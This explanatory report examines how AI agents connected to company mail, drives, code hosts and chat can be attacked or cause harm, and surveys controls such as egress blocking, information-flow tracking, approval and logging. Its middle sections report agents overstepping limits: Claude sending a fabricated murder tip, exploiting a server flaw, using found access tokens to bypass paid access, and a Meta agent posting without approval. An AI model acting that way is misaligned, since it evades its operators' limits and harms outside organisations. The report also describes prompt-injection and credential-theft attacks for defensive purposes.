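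eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* describes the thefts as a weakness of browser logins more than a failure of Claude's security. A study by Okta, which sells protection against stolen sessions, supports this. It examined data from 5,871 infected computers that criminals had released for free on 2 August.

| Provider | Login tokens found | Not yet expired | Computers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
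| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |

About 7% of the infected computers held an Anthropic token, and 71% held a Google token. The Google and Microsoft figures include personal accounts, and some unexpired tokens may have already stopped working because their owners signed out. The percentages come from a single batch of stolen data and may not hold for other infections.

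A newer technique ties a session to one device so that a copied cookie fails elsewhere. Chrome on Windows has supported it since version 145, released in March 2026, but each website also has to adopt it.

### Could a stolen Claude session open company mail?

According to one analysis of the thefts, a stolen session could reach company mail through connections that administrators couldn't revoke. The access to mail is plausible, since Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says Claude can search a connected Gmail account and, with approval, send messages from it. Approval offers little protection, because the thief would be the one giving it. But the damage Anthropic described was financial, and nobody appears to have reported a thief using a stolen session to read company mail.

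When a company manages its employees' Google accounts, its administrators can see which outside apps have accessed company data, how many people use each one and which services it requested. They can block an app completely. They can also restrict Gmail or Drive, which revokes the tokens of every app they haven't marked as trusted. Some companies already require an administrator to approve Claude before any employee can connect it.

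The warning is more accurate for the Claude administrator. On the Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to enable the Google connections before members can use them. But these connections are also available with personal Claude accounts, which the company's Claude administrator doesn't control. If the analyst in the example company linked a work mailbox to a personal account, the Google administrator would have to cut off the connection.

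That administrator might not notice the connection immediately, because details of a new app typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear. Blocking Claude could also disconnect colleagues who use it legitimately. Cutting off Gmail wouldn't erase mail Claude had already retrieved. Anthropic stores it with the chat, so a thief still logged in could read it there.

For many victims, a stolen Google session may be a greater danger than the route through Claude. Okta found Google tokens on about ten times as many computers as Anthropic tokens. If a computer has both, a thief who wants the victim's email can try the Google session directly.

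### Secrets in public code

An application secret belongs to a program, so a thief who uses one may not need an employee's account. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, describes attackers who searched GitHub for such secrets using ARTEX, a framework for running AI agents that carry out attacks. The attackers' agents then used the secrets to take over the applications they belonged to and act in several ways inside the organisations that used those applications.

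In these attacks, AI agents took over applications that didn't have to contain any AI themselves. An agent connected through OAuth would be exposed in the same way. If the engineer accidentally saved the agent's application secret in one of the example company's public repositories, an automated search could find it before a colleague did. The company would have to issue a new secret even if it deleted the file, because the old one would remain in the repository's history and someone might already have copied it.

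A stolen AI credential doesn't always expose company data. In early November, Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, connected breaches at three software suppliers with a wider trend of hackers stealing AI access tokens to run models at other people's expense. Such a token may give access only to the model. The victim gets the bill, which came to nearly $1 million for one organisation in a case cited by Okta, but the thief doesn't necessarily get access to the victim's mailbox. A stolen agent session is more dangerous because it also gives the thief access to the services connected to the agent.

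### BodySnatcher

An attacker can also impersonate a user without stealing anything from that user. In October 2025, AppOmni, a company that secures business software, found a flaw that allowed this and named it BodySnatcher. It affected ServiceNow, a platform companies use for internal help desks and other office processes.

Outside programs could pass chat messages to ServiceNow's agents. Each program used a shared secret to show that it was allowed to send messages, and an email address to identify the user it was sending them for. But the secret was the same for different customers, and a user's email address is usually easy to find. An attacker with both could give agents instructions as that user, without a password or a second login check.

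AppOmni showed that an attacker could impersonate an administrator this way and have an agent create a new account with full privileges. ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts by the end of October.

The agent had little chance of detecting the fraud because ServiceNow's own software had identified the attacker as the administrator. Labels that name an account's owner, like those So and colleagues tested, can't help when the software has already accepted a false identity.

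### What agents add to an old problem

The attackers in the Drift case never had to influence the model, so the same attack could have worked against an ordinary chat program. CYFIRMA classifies the breach as an attack on a software supplier whose product happened to use AI. The underlying weakness is also old, since IFTTT already held overly broad tokens for its users' linked services in 2017.

Agents probably increase the number of such tokens. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes how employees connect personal assistants to work accounts by approving an OAuth request, saving a password in the agent's browser or creating a long-lasting key. If the company lets employees approve outside apps, clicking "Allow" may be enough to grant access. The article promotes better management of these connections and doesn't measure how common they are.

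Agents may also receive broader permissions than other software because people expect them to handle requests that nobody has thought of yet. By contrast, the developer of a program that copies new sales leads into Salesforce can request only the permissions that task needs. The broad access that Vercel's employee gave to Context.ai fits this pattern, but one case can't show that agents generally receive more access.

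An agent supplier may also hold a more valuable set of tokens for each customer than IFTTT did. If 700 companies each connected a mailbox, a drive, a code host and a data warehouse, an attacker who broke into the supplier's token store could find tokens for 2,800 connections. Keeping credentials away from the model, as Claude Tag does, doesn't protect them from an attacker who breaks into the system that stores them.

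The clearest added risk is that the agent can do the thief's work. With a raw warehouse token, a thief has to find out how the company organises its tables and then write queries. If the thief is logged in to the analyst's agent instead, they can ask in plain English for the largest customers and their contracts, and the agent will search several services and combine the results. The model may refuse a suspicious request, and the conversation leaves a record, but a thief who is in a hurry or doesn't know the company's systems may accept those disadvantages.

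## How far does an agent's mistake spread when nobody attacks?

An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by misreading a request or going too far in carrying it out. An accident requires fewer conditions than a theft. In the example channel, an accidental leak requires only a store and an exit, which can be paired in 12 ways, and a damaging change requires only one connection with write access.

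### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action in the right place | The analyst asks for one corrected total in a spreadsheet, and the agent overwrites the whole column | What the agent may change in that file |
| Right action in the wrong place | The engineer asks the agent to remove a file from a test repository, and it removes the file of the same name from the live one | Whether one credential opens both repositories |
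| Disclosure to the wrong audience | The director asks about a salary, and the agent answers where the contractor can read it | Which private data the agent can read, and who reads its posts |
| Working around a restriction instead of stopping | A database rejects the agent's login, so the agent looks for another one | Every credential and system the agent can find |

The first three errors involve access that somebody granted on purpose, so an administrator can limit the damage in advance. Because the warehouse credential permits only queries, the agent can misreport the spending but can't corrupt the records. An agent that can write to 20 repositories has 19 wrong choices each time, and restricting its write access to one repository prevents it from picking the wrong one.

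Workarounds are harder to plan for, because the agent may use access that nobody meant to give it. The administrator's list of connections doesn't include a password in an old file or a flaw in another organisation's server.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described several errors of this sort in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police.

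Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Claude's instructions, which barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. In the tip, Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

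Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, its mistake was doing this on a real police department's form rather than a practice form, where an invented entry would be harmless.

The harm was small. The tip ended up as spam and never reached the centre that vets tips. The police found no sign that anyone had breached their systems, but they still objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a murder.

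The police also called the delay "unacceptable". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and alerted the police nine days later, on 7 October. A note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. An automated test, like an overnight routine, may run with nobody reading each result.

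Anthropic has shut down the testing process responsible and turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its new tools blocked every case in the report in tests, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this is weak evidence that the tools would catch a different mistake. The company acknowledged that training alone isn't enough yet.

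### When Claude didn't stop

Anthropic attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, an Associated Press report in Fortune, 2026).

In one case, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in the university's server and used the flaw to run commands there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map directly. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool.

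One of the token cases happened during ordinary work, when an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for a statistics project that needed data from a state agency. The agency charged for access to its database but also had a public dashboard. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude took an access token from the dashboard and used it to query the database without paying.

The researcher had a legitimate project, and nobody had planted an instruction. Claude treated a missing permission as a technical problem and solved it. The potential harm depended on what the agency's token allowed. Anthropic reports that, to its knowledge, none of its cases involved customer data, and it considers the real-world impact minimal.

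The same habit could do much more damage inside a company. Suppose the engineer in the example channel asks the agent to repair a test database, and the agent's login fails. The agent searches the code host and finds a token that a colleague saved there for a minor job. If that token can only read the production database, the agent may copy data it shouldn't have. If the token also permits deletion, the agent may delete the company's live records while trying to make the repair. The agent makes the same mistake in both cases, but the damage depends on the permissions someone gave the token months earlier.

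### The incident at Meta

An agent can also cause damage through a person who follows its advice. In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. According to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, a software engineer used an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw to analyse the question. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

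An AI agent at Meta should have shown its answer only to the engineer who had requested the analysis, according to a Meta spokesperson in *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*. The answer was wrong, and the employee who had asked the question followed it. For about two hours, Meta engineers could open a large amount of sensitive user and company data that they were not authorised to see.

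The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data, and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made the data public.

Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1* reports Meta's account that a human made the changes that exposed the data, and that the agent took no technical action except to post the bad advice. Several headlines called the agent "rogue", which suggests instead that it opened the data itself.

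Here the agent gave wrong advice and gave it to the wrong audience. If it had answered only the engineer, the engineer might have noticed the problem, but might also have passed the advice on.

Meta's spokesperson pointed out that a human could also give bad advice (The Guardian, 2026), and the employee had some warning because the post was labeled as written by AI. But the comparison applies only to the wrong answer and doesn't explain why the agent could publish on the forum without the approval of the person using it.

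The agent's list of connections would have been a poor guide to the possible damage. In effect, the agent needed only the ability to post, because a person with much wider permissions read the post and acted on it. In the example channel, even if the agent's account lacks permission to change who can open the salary folder, the agent can still tell the director, who has that permission, to change the setting.

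### How often do such mistakes happen?

Only individual reports exist for shared agents in ordinary companies. Tests such as *MCPHunt* and *PiSAs* measure accidental disclosure, but in tasks that researchers invented. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic is still reviewing transcripts, including records of its own internal use, so its list of incidents may grow.

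Companies don't always promptly report incidents involving their own AI agents. In a security test in May, Google's Gemini guessed its way into websites belonging to three real companies. According to Bot Mutiny, Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached the company. Google says the model stopped each time.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred in hacking tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests where Claude might have had internet access. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and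 found no others as severe.

Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is far lower mainly because the wider search included many transcripts in which Claude had no opportunity to reach an outside system. Neither figure is a rate for office work, where agents have outside access every day but nobody asks them to hack anything.

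The highest rate comes from the most extreme conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

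Monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to a rate for general use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety document for that model, gives upper limits of 0.01% of the model's responses for working around restrictions and 0.0002% for unauthorised data transfers. If a company ran 1,000 tasks a day with 50 responses each, those limits would allow up to five workarounds a day and one unauthorised transfer every ten days. The true numbers could be much lower, or higher if the monitoring missed cases. The limits also apply to only one model, and another model with different tools might behave differently.

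### Which mistakes can a company undo?

| What the agent did | How the company can undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a draft | Delete the draft | Nothing, if nobody used it |
| Changed a file with saved versions | Restore the earlier version | Colleagues may lose correct changes they made later |
| Posted in a channel | Delete the post | Readers remember it or have copied it |
| Sent mail outside the company | Send a correction | The recipient keeps the original |
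| Gave people access to private data | Remove the access | Anything they read or copied |
| Deleted records but not the backup | Restore the backup | Changes since the last backup are lost |
| Deleted the records and every backup | None, unless another copy exists | The loss is permanent |

The row of the table an error falls into depends on the agent's permissions. Suppose an agent addresses a confidential report to the wrong supplier. If it can only write drafts, the analyst can correct the address before any harm is done. If it can send mail, the report may reach the supplier, and the company can then only ask the supplier to delete it.

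Backups protect a company from an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't delete them too. If one credential controls both the database and its backups, an agent trying to clean up an account may delete both. A backup in a separate account that the agent has no credential for would survive.

The harm also depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. If the shared drive keeps earlier versions of a file for 30 days, the company can easily restore a spreadsheet that the agent damaged yesterday. But if the damage goes unnoticed for 72 days, as the police tip did, the last correct version will have been deleted six weeks earlier.

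Disclosure is the hardest mistake to assess. Meta closed the access after two hours, but that didn't erase what people had already seen. A company in that position has to check its logs to find out who opened what, and those logs don't record whether someone remembers details such as a salary.

### One error in several services

Suppose the agent misreads an invoice for $4,100 as $41,000. It enters the amount in a spreadsheet on the shared drive, posts it in the thread, emails the supplier to question the bill and saves a note that cloud costs have risen sharply. The next morning a routine copies the spreadsheet's total into the monthly report. The error is now in five places, including the supplier's inbox.

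Within a single database, software can group several changes into a *transaction*, so that either all of them take effect or none do. The mailbox, the drive and the chat program don't share a transaction, so someone has to find each copy of the mistake and correct it by that service's own method. A sent email can't be corrected.

Even if every copy were correctable, the chance of missing one would grow with their number. If the company has a probability *q* of finding and correcting each of *n* copies, and the copies are independent, the chance of correcting them all is:

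*q*ⁿ

If *q*, the chance of finding each copy, is 90% and each is found independently, the chance of finding every copy is 90% when there is one but only about 59% when there are five. A careful employee with a good log could do much better, because finding the first copy may lead to the rest.

The order of the corrections matters too. If the analyst corrects the monthly report first, the routine may copy the wrong total back from the spreadsheet the next morning. If the analyst corrects the spreadsheet but not the saved note, the agent may still tell the director that costs have risen. The director may already have cut another budget to pay for the supposed increase, and restoring an earlier version of a file would not undo that decision.

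The search is easier if the agent has its own account, because each service's log then separates the agent's changes from the director's.

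## Which controls limit an agent's reach, and what do they cost?

A company can take access away from an agent, block certain actions with software outside the model, require a person to approve certain actions, or keep records of what happened. The table lists the control with the strongest guarantee first.

| Control | What it can stop | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or dividing connections | Anything that needs the missing access | Misuse of the remaining access | Some requests become impossible |
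| Blocking outside addresses by default | Data sent to sites nobody approved | Leaks through approved sites and services | Someone has to maintain the list |
| Tracking where data came from | A stranger's text choosing the agent's actions | False data and hostile colleagues | Tasks the agent can't plan in advance |
| Human approval | Actions the reviewer recognises as harmful | Careless approvals, and anything the agent has already read | Delays and interruptions |
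| Records | Nothing directly | The original damage | Storage, review and another place to protect |

### Removing and dividing connections

An agent can't use access it doesn't have, however badly the model behaves. Stopping the agent in the example channel from sending mail or writing in folders that outsiders can open would cut its possible routes for theft from 36 to 12. Stopping it from commenting on public repositories as well would remove the remaining 12. Employees would then have to send every email and publish every comment themselves.

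Splitting the connections between two agents also reduces the number of routes, even if the company keeps every permission. Suppose one agent has the mailbox and the warehouse. With one source, two stores and one exit, that agent has two routes. The other agent has the drive and the code host. With two sources, two stores and two exits, it has eight routes, which brings the total to 10.

A single agent with four services can compare any of six pairs, but the two agents, with two services each, can compare only two pairs. The analyst could still check invoices against the warehouse, but not the warehouse against a budget on the drive. The reduction in routes also depends on keeping the agents apart. If both work in the same thread, an instruction planted in an email could pass from one to the other in an ordinary reply.

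Claude Tag divides access by channel. Anthropic gives Claude a separate identity in each private channel and a single identity for all of a workspace's public channels. Pluto Security tested the boundary by asking Claude in one channel to summarise a different, private channel. Claude refused even when the person asking was a member of the private channel, but answered when asked inside that channel. This is less convenient for members, who have to go to the private channel to ask about it.

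A company can also narrow a single connection. Pluto Security recommends giving Claude access to specific repositories instead of all of them. When Claude copies a repository into its sandbox, it loads the repository's instruction file as project settings, so anyone who can edit that file may be able to influence Claude. In Pluto's tests, Claude followed a harmless formatting rule from such a file but refused rules that would have made it take an action.

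### Short-lived permissions

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends short-lived credentials that work only for one task and one service. A routine that uses the warehouse for ten minutes on each of 22 working days needs access for less than four hours a month, while a permanent credential would be valid for about 720. A thief who copied a short-lived credential would usually find it had expired.

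Limiting a credential to ten minutes helps much less against prompt injection, because the agent still holds the credential when it reads the hostile email. An attacker can also do damage with a stolen credential before it expires, as the three-minute Cloudflare database theft showed.

Short-lived permissions suit occasional tasks best. Frontier Model Forum notes that granting and revoking access for each task conflicts with recurring work, such as updating a calendar from a mailbox every day. The routine no longer runs by itself if a person has to renew the permission each morning, but with automatic renewal nobody checks whether the routine still needs access.

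### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start again with an empty context window, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's condition that the agent can send data out, because it also covers attacks that destroy or alter data.

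The analyst's invoice comparison needs mail from outside (A) and the warehouse (B), so the agent should lose C. For example, it could prepare an email to the supplier and leave the analyst to send it. The company could instead remove A by letting the agent read only mail from trusted senders. But the agent would miss the first invoice from a new supplier, and an attacker who took over a trusted supplier's mailbox could still reach the agent.

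Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session if the change breaks the path from hostile text to private data to an outside action. The agent could first look up cloud prices on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens the warehouse. A hostile web page might still distort the comparison, but it couldn't make the agent send the records out.

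The rule is harder to apply to people in the channel. If the company trusts the contractor, it won't count the contractor's messages as untrustworthy input, and an instruction to copy every future report could get through. If it doesn't, the agent has property A whenever it reads the thread. Posting an answer in the thread may also count as external communication, since the contractor can read it.

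Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it suits background work poorly when human approval would be disruptive. Many routines are background work of this kind. For example, a nightly job that reads the shared mailbox, checks the warehouse and emails suppliers has all three properties, but it runs when nobody is available to approve the emails.

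### The case for generous access

Every restriction described so far makes the agent less useful. In Anthropic's experience, teams get the most from Claude when they connect it to many of their services. There is much less reason to use a shared agent if someone has to collect the figures and paste them into the thread.

Tight limits can also shift risk to other tools, because employees may connect ones their administrators don't know about when the official agent can't do a task. The attacker in the Vercel breach got in through an AI tool that an employee had connected to a company account. Nobody appears to have measured how often employees work around limits this way, but the possibility is a good reason to check which tasks a restriction will block before imposing it.

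A company can let an agent read widely if it strictly limits where the agent can send data. If an agent has three sources and no exit, another internal database adds no route for outside theft. With one exit, the same database adds three routes, and with three exits it adds nine. The agent could still reveal data to colleagues who shouldn't see it, so it should read only material that everyone in the channel may see.

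### Keeping credentials away from the agent

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test in which an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to run what looked like a colleague's routine task in Claude Code. The instructions also told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

Training against prompt injection offered little protection because the instruction came from the user. The same could happen in a shared session if the analyst pastes in a prompt the contractor prepared. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have helped, such as keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them or blocking the outside address.

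Claude Tag does the first of these with Agent Proxy, the checkpoint that attaches credentials outside the sandbox. Users lose little convenience, but Claude can connect to services only in ways the proxy supports. Anthropic says the proxy carries only web traffic, so Claude can't use a database's own network protocol. In July, Pluto Security also found that Claude couldn't connect to a service reachable only inside a company's private network.

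Some companies protect their systems by accepting requests only from known network addresses. This check can't identify a company's own agent, because Anthropic uses one range of addresses for all its services. The list of websites attached to each credential limits which of the company's systems Claude can call.

### Blocking outside addresses by default

*Egress control* is a rule outside the model that limits which external addresses an agent can contact. Claude Tag blocks an address unless at least one of three settings allows it: the websites attached to a credential, a list of websites that need no credential, or the sandbox's general network setting. A broad setting can therefore undo a narrow one. According to Anthropic, a new sandbox can reach a documented set of software libraries and developer sites by default, but an administrator can choose a stricter level.

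Pluto's testers confirmed that the block works. They asked Claude to contact a server that none of the settings allowed, and the proxy refused the connection. They also asked Claude to summarise an ordinary-looking page on a server they controlled, and the proxy blocked the request before any of the page loaded.

Web search is an exception because it runs on Anthropic's servers, outside the proxy's rules. Claude can quote a page that appeared in a search even if it can't open the page, so search still brings in text from strangers. If the company trusts Anthropic with the queries, the example channel would have 48 possible routes with search alone, compared with 64 with unrestricted browsing.

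Blocking unknown addresses doesn't remove any of the original 36 routes, because an administrator has approved the mailbox, the drive and the code host, and each can pass data to outsiders. The block also doesn't stop Slack's link previews, so Pluto had to exclude Slack's visits from its results.

Approving an address can also allow more than the administrator intended. In the attack on Anthropic's Cowork mentioned earlier, a hostile file contained a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude used the key to upload the victim's files to that account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination.

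Anthropic fixed this by making the proxy also check which account a request uses. It now thinks of an approved address as a "capability grant", because approving one permits everything the site can do.

Egress control can also make an agent more convenient to use. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that blocks the network by default and limits where the agent can write. Because this reduced the damage the agent could do, it could take more actions without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

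### Tracking where data came from

If a supplier is on an agent's list of approved addresses, the agent can send it the company's salary file as easily as a question. In principle, *information-flow control* can allow the question and block the file. A program outside the model labels data by its origin and sensitivity, then blocks movements that the company has forbidden.

CaMeL is a research design that works this way. Frontier Model Forum describes how it turns a user's request into code in a restricted language similar to Python. A special interpreter, the program that runs this code, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces the rules. Suppose the analyst asks the agent to find last month's cloud invoice in the mailbox and add the total to a spreadsheet on the drive:

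1. A model reads the analyst's request, but not the mail, and writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and writes it to the named spreadsheet.
2. The interpreter fetches the invoice and labels it as outside text that only certain employees may read.
3. The program passes the invoice to a model that has no tools and can return only a number. The number keeps the invoice's labels.
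4. Before writing to the drive, the interpreter compares those labels with the spreadsheet's permissions. If an outside partner can open the spreadsheet, it stops.
5. If the rules allow the change, the interpreter writes the number to the spreadsheet.

An instruction in the invoice to email the warehouse records to a stranger has no effect, because the program has no step that reads those records or sends mail. If the labels and rules are correct, this protection is stronger than a filter that catches most attacks, because it doesn't depend on a model recognising the instruction as hostile.

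CaMeL can't ensure that the invoice is accurate, so a supplier who writes $41,000 instead of $4,100 can still put the wrong number in the spreadsheet. It also doesn't protect against a hostile request from someone the system trusts. If the contractor may give instructions and asks for a copy in an outside folder, the program will include that step, and only a separate rule about the folder can stop it.

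These controls are most limiting when the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads. It can easily plan "Add the invoice total to this spreadsheet" in advance, but the steps for "Read the supplier's email and do whatever is needed" depend on the email. The company can let the agent replan after reading it, but the supplier's text then influences the new plan. Someone also has to write the rules and keep the labels accurate across every connected service.

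### What Harness-MU adds, and what it costs

Harness-MU, the system by Fan and colleagues that protected the secrets in Muses-Bench, uses simpler rules to govern several users. It looks up permissions, keeps sessions separate and runs a final program that checks each reply. It also uses a model to plan how to treat each person, for example by answering fully, refusing politely or deferring to someone with more authority.

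The perfect privacy score came almost entirely from the final program. Before it removed any leaks, DeepSeek scored 93.2% on privacy, compared with 92.6% in the ordinary setup, and Gemini scored 93.9%, compared with 94.0%. Giving each user a separate session therefore barely changed these models' privacy scores, evidently because some sessions for unauthorised users still contained the secret. Keeping the secret out of those sessions would be safer.

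The separate sessions and the planning step made the agent more useful. Harness-MU also followed the highest-ranking users' instructions more accurately when users' requests conflicted, as the percentages in the table show.

| Model | Ordinary setup | Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87 | 97 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 85 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 31 | 78 |

These gains are somewhat inflated, because the final program ran the same checks the researchers used for scoring and showed the model which ones it had failed. But GPT-4.1 nano had already reached 72% before it got this feedback, so most of its improvement came from other changes.

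Harness-MU needed about 51 model calls per test conversation instead of six, and about five times as many tokens, the units of text companies usually pay for when they use a model. It still finished 11% sooner, in 131 seconds instead of 148, because the separate sessions ran at the same time.

Fan and colleagues tested only replies. They suggest also testing actions, such as changing a database or sending email. An agent with many connections can do the most damage through these actions.

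### Approval before an agent acts

Requiring approval allows case-by-case decisions on actions that a fixed rule would have to allow or forbid completely. In OpenAI's workspace agents, an administrator decides which actions each app may offer, and within those limits, changes require approval by default. Builders can alter that default, but they can't remove every limit because, according to OpenAI, administrators can also restrict the details of an action across the whole company.

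A person can recognise that an action is wrong even when it breaks no technical rule. In OpenAI's example, an agent processing invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to end. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, so it could renew the subscription to keep the invoices moving. But renewing would commit the company to a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to sign.

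Approval comes too late to protect information the agent has already read. OpenAI points out that rejecting an outgoing email doesn't undo the search behind it, and the agent may disclose the same information some other way. In the example channel, the contractor could see a salary in the thread before the analyst rejects the email that quotes it.

### How carefully do people approve?

Anthropic has reported that users approve 93%, and later 97%, of Claude Code's permission requests. These rates alone don't show that users are careless, since most of the requests are probably safe.

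*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) provides better evidence from an experiment. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

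Anthropic also tested the same commands with *auto mode*, which uses a model to check each action and block those it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the human reviewers had approved. It missed only six that the reviewers had rejected, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943.

Employees might take more care than the testers, who worked in an artificial environment and had no code or customers of their own to protect. The commands were also technical, and a finance director might be much better at judging a payment than a programmer is at judging a command after reviewing dozens that afternoon. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The main drawback for users is that auto mode sometimes blocks safe commands, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include how often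 this happened in the experiment.

Automatic review has had mixed results in attack tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, wrote artificial attacks to find weaknesses in auto mode. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a separate test of planted instructions, OpenAI's similar system reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so that result is little evidence of how much auto mode helped.

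People pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of its requests for single actions. A company should therefore ask people to judge a whole plan, or the few actions it can't undo, and leave routine checks to software. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Who should approve in a shared session?

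In the example channel, the person who makes a request may be the wrong person to approve it. If the contractor asks the agent to export customer records, the contractor's approval adds no protection. Approval from whichever colleague is available is little better, because that colleague may know nothing about the records.

The best approver is usually whoever is responsible for the data or the action. The director could approve anything involving salaries, and the engineer could approve changes to private code. In Claude Tag, for example, only the owner of a personal connection sees the permission request and the button that stops the task, according to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*.

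Anthropic prevents Slack guests from approving tool requests that use the channel's shared connections, and nothing happens if they click "approve". This blocks the contractor only if the company has registered them as a guest.

Requiring a second person's approval adds limited protection. If each reviewer rejects 13.6% of dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's experiment, and they judge independently, both will approve about 75% of them, compared with about 86% for a single reviewer. A second approval also takes longer, and a task may have to wait until an approver returns from holiday. That delay is easier to justify for a large payment than for a calendar entry.

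### What the records show

Records don't prevent damage, but without them a company may not know what to repair. When Claude Tag's proxy blocked Pluto's test request, the network log recorded the address, the reason for the refusal, who had asked and the Slack thread. But when Claude created an issue on GitHub, the testers found no record of it in the log for that hour or the hours around it.

Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* stated in July that the log left out traffic to code repositories and MCP servers. In the example channel, the log would have missed traffic to the code host. If the company had connected the mailbox and the drive through MCP, the log could have missed traffic to all three.

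By December, Anthropic was describing the log as "best effort" and warning that it might omit requests. The warning doesn't establish whether the log now includes code-host and MCP traffic. Anthropic advises companies to check the connected service's own log as well. Companies on the Enterprise plan can also retrieve transcripts of Claude's sessions, which include its tool calls and their results.

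Tracing an action to a person still takes some work because Anthropic provides no single list of every task and who requested it. Pull requests link back to the Slack thread, but most other services record only Claude's account. According to Anthropic's July and December documentation, each routine's details show who created it, although Pluto's testers had reported that the creator was missing.

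OpenAI's logs for workspace agents seem more complete, judging by the company's April 2026 description. According to OpenAI, they record the agent's messages, each request to a connected app, and the request's completion. Because they record the calls themselves and not just network traffic, calls to an app connected through MCP should still appear in the log. But nobody appears to have tested this as Pluto tested Anthropic's logs.

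OpenAI groups its log entries into files covering about ten minutes, and 99% of events appear within 30 minutes. The logs can be used to investigate a bad routine the same morning, but they arrive too late to stop a theft that takes three minutes.

An attack can look normal even in a complete log. Anthropic warns that if hostile text leads an agent to send a file, the log shows only a successful call that the agent was authorised to make. An investigator also needs to see what the agent read beforehand. Transcripts show this, but a transcript containing the results of a salary search is another copy of the salaries that the company has to protect.

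### Standards for an agent's identity

Logs and permissions would work better if every service could identify which agent was acting, for whom and on what task. OpenAI recommends creating a token for each task that identifies the agent and the person or system that started the work. Software then exchanges that token for a short-lived credential that works only for one service and purpose.

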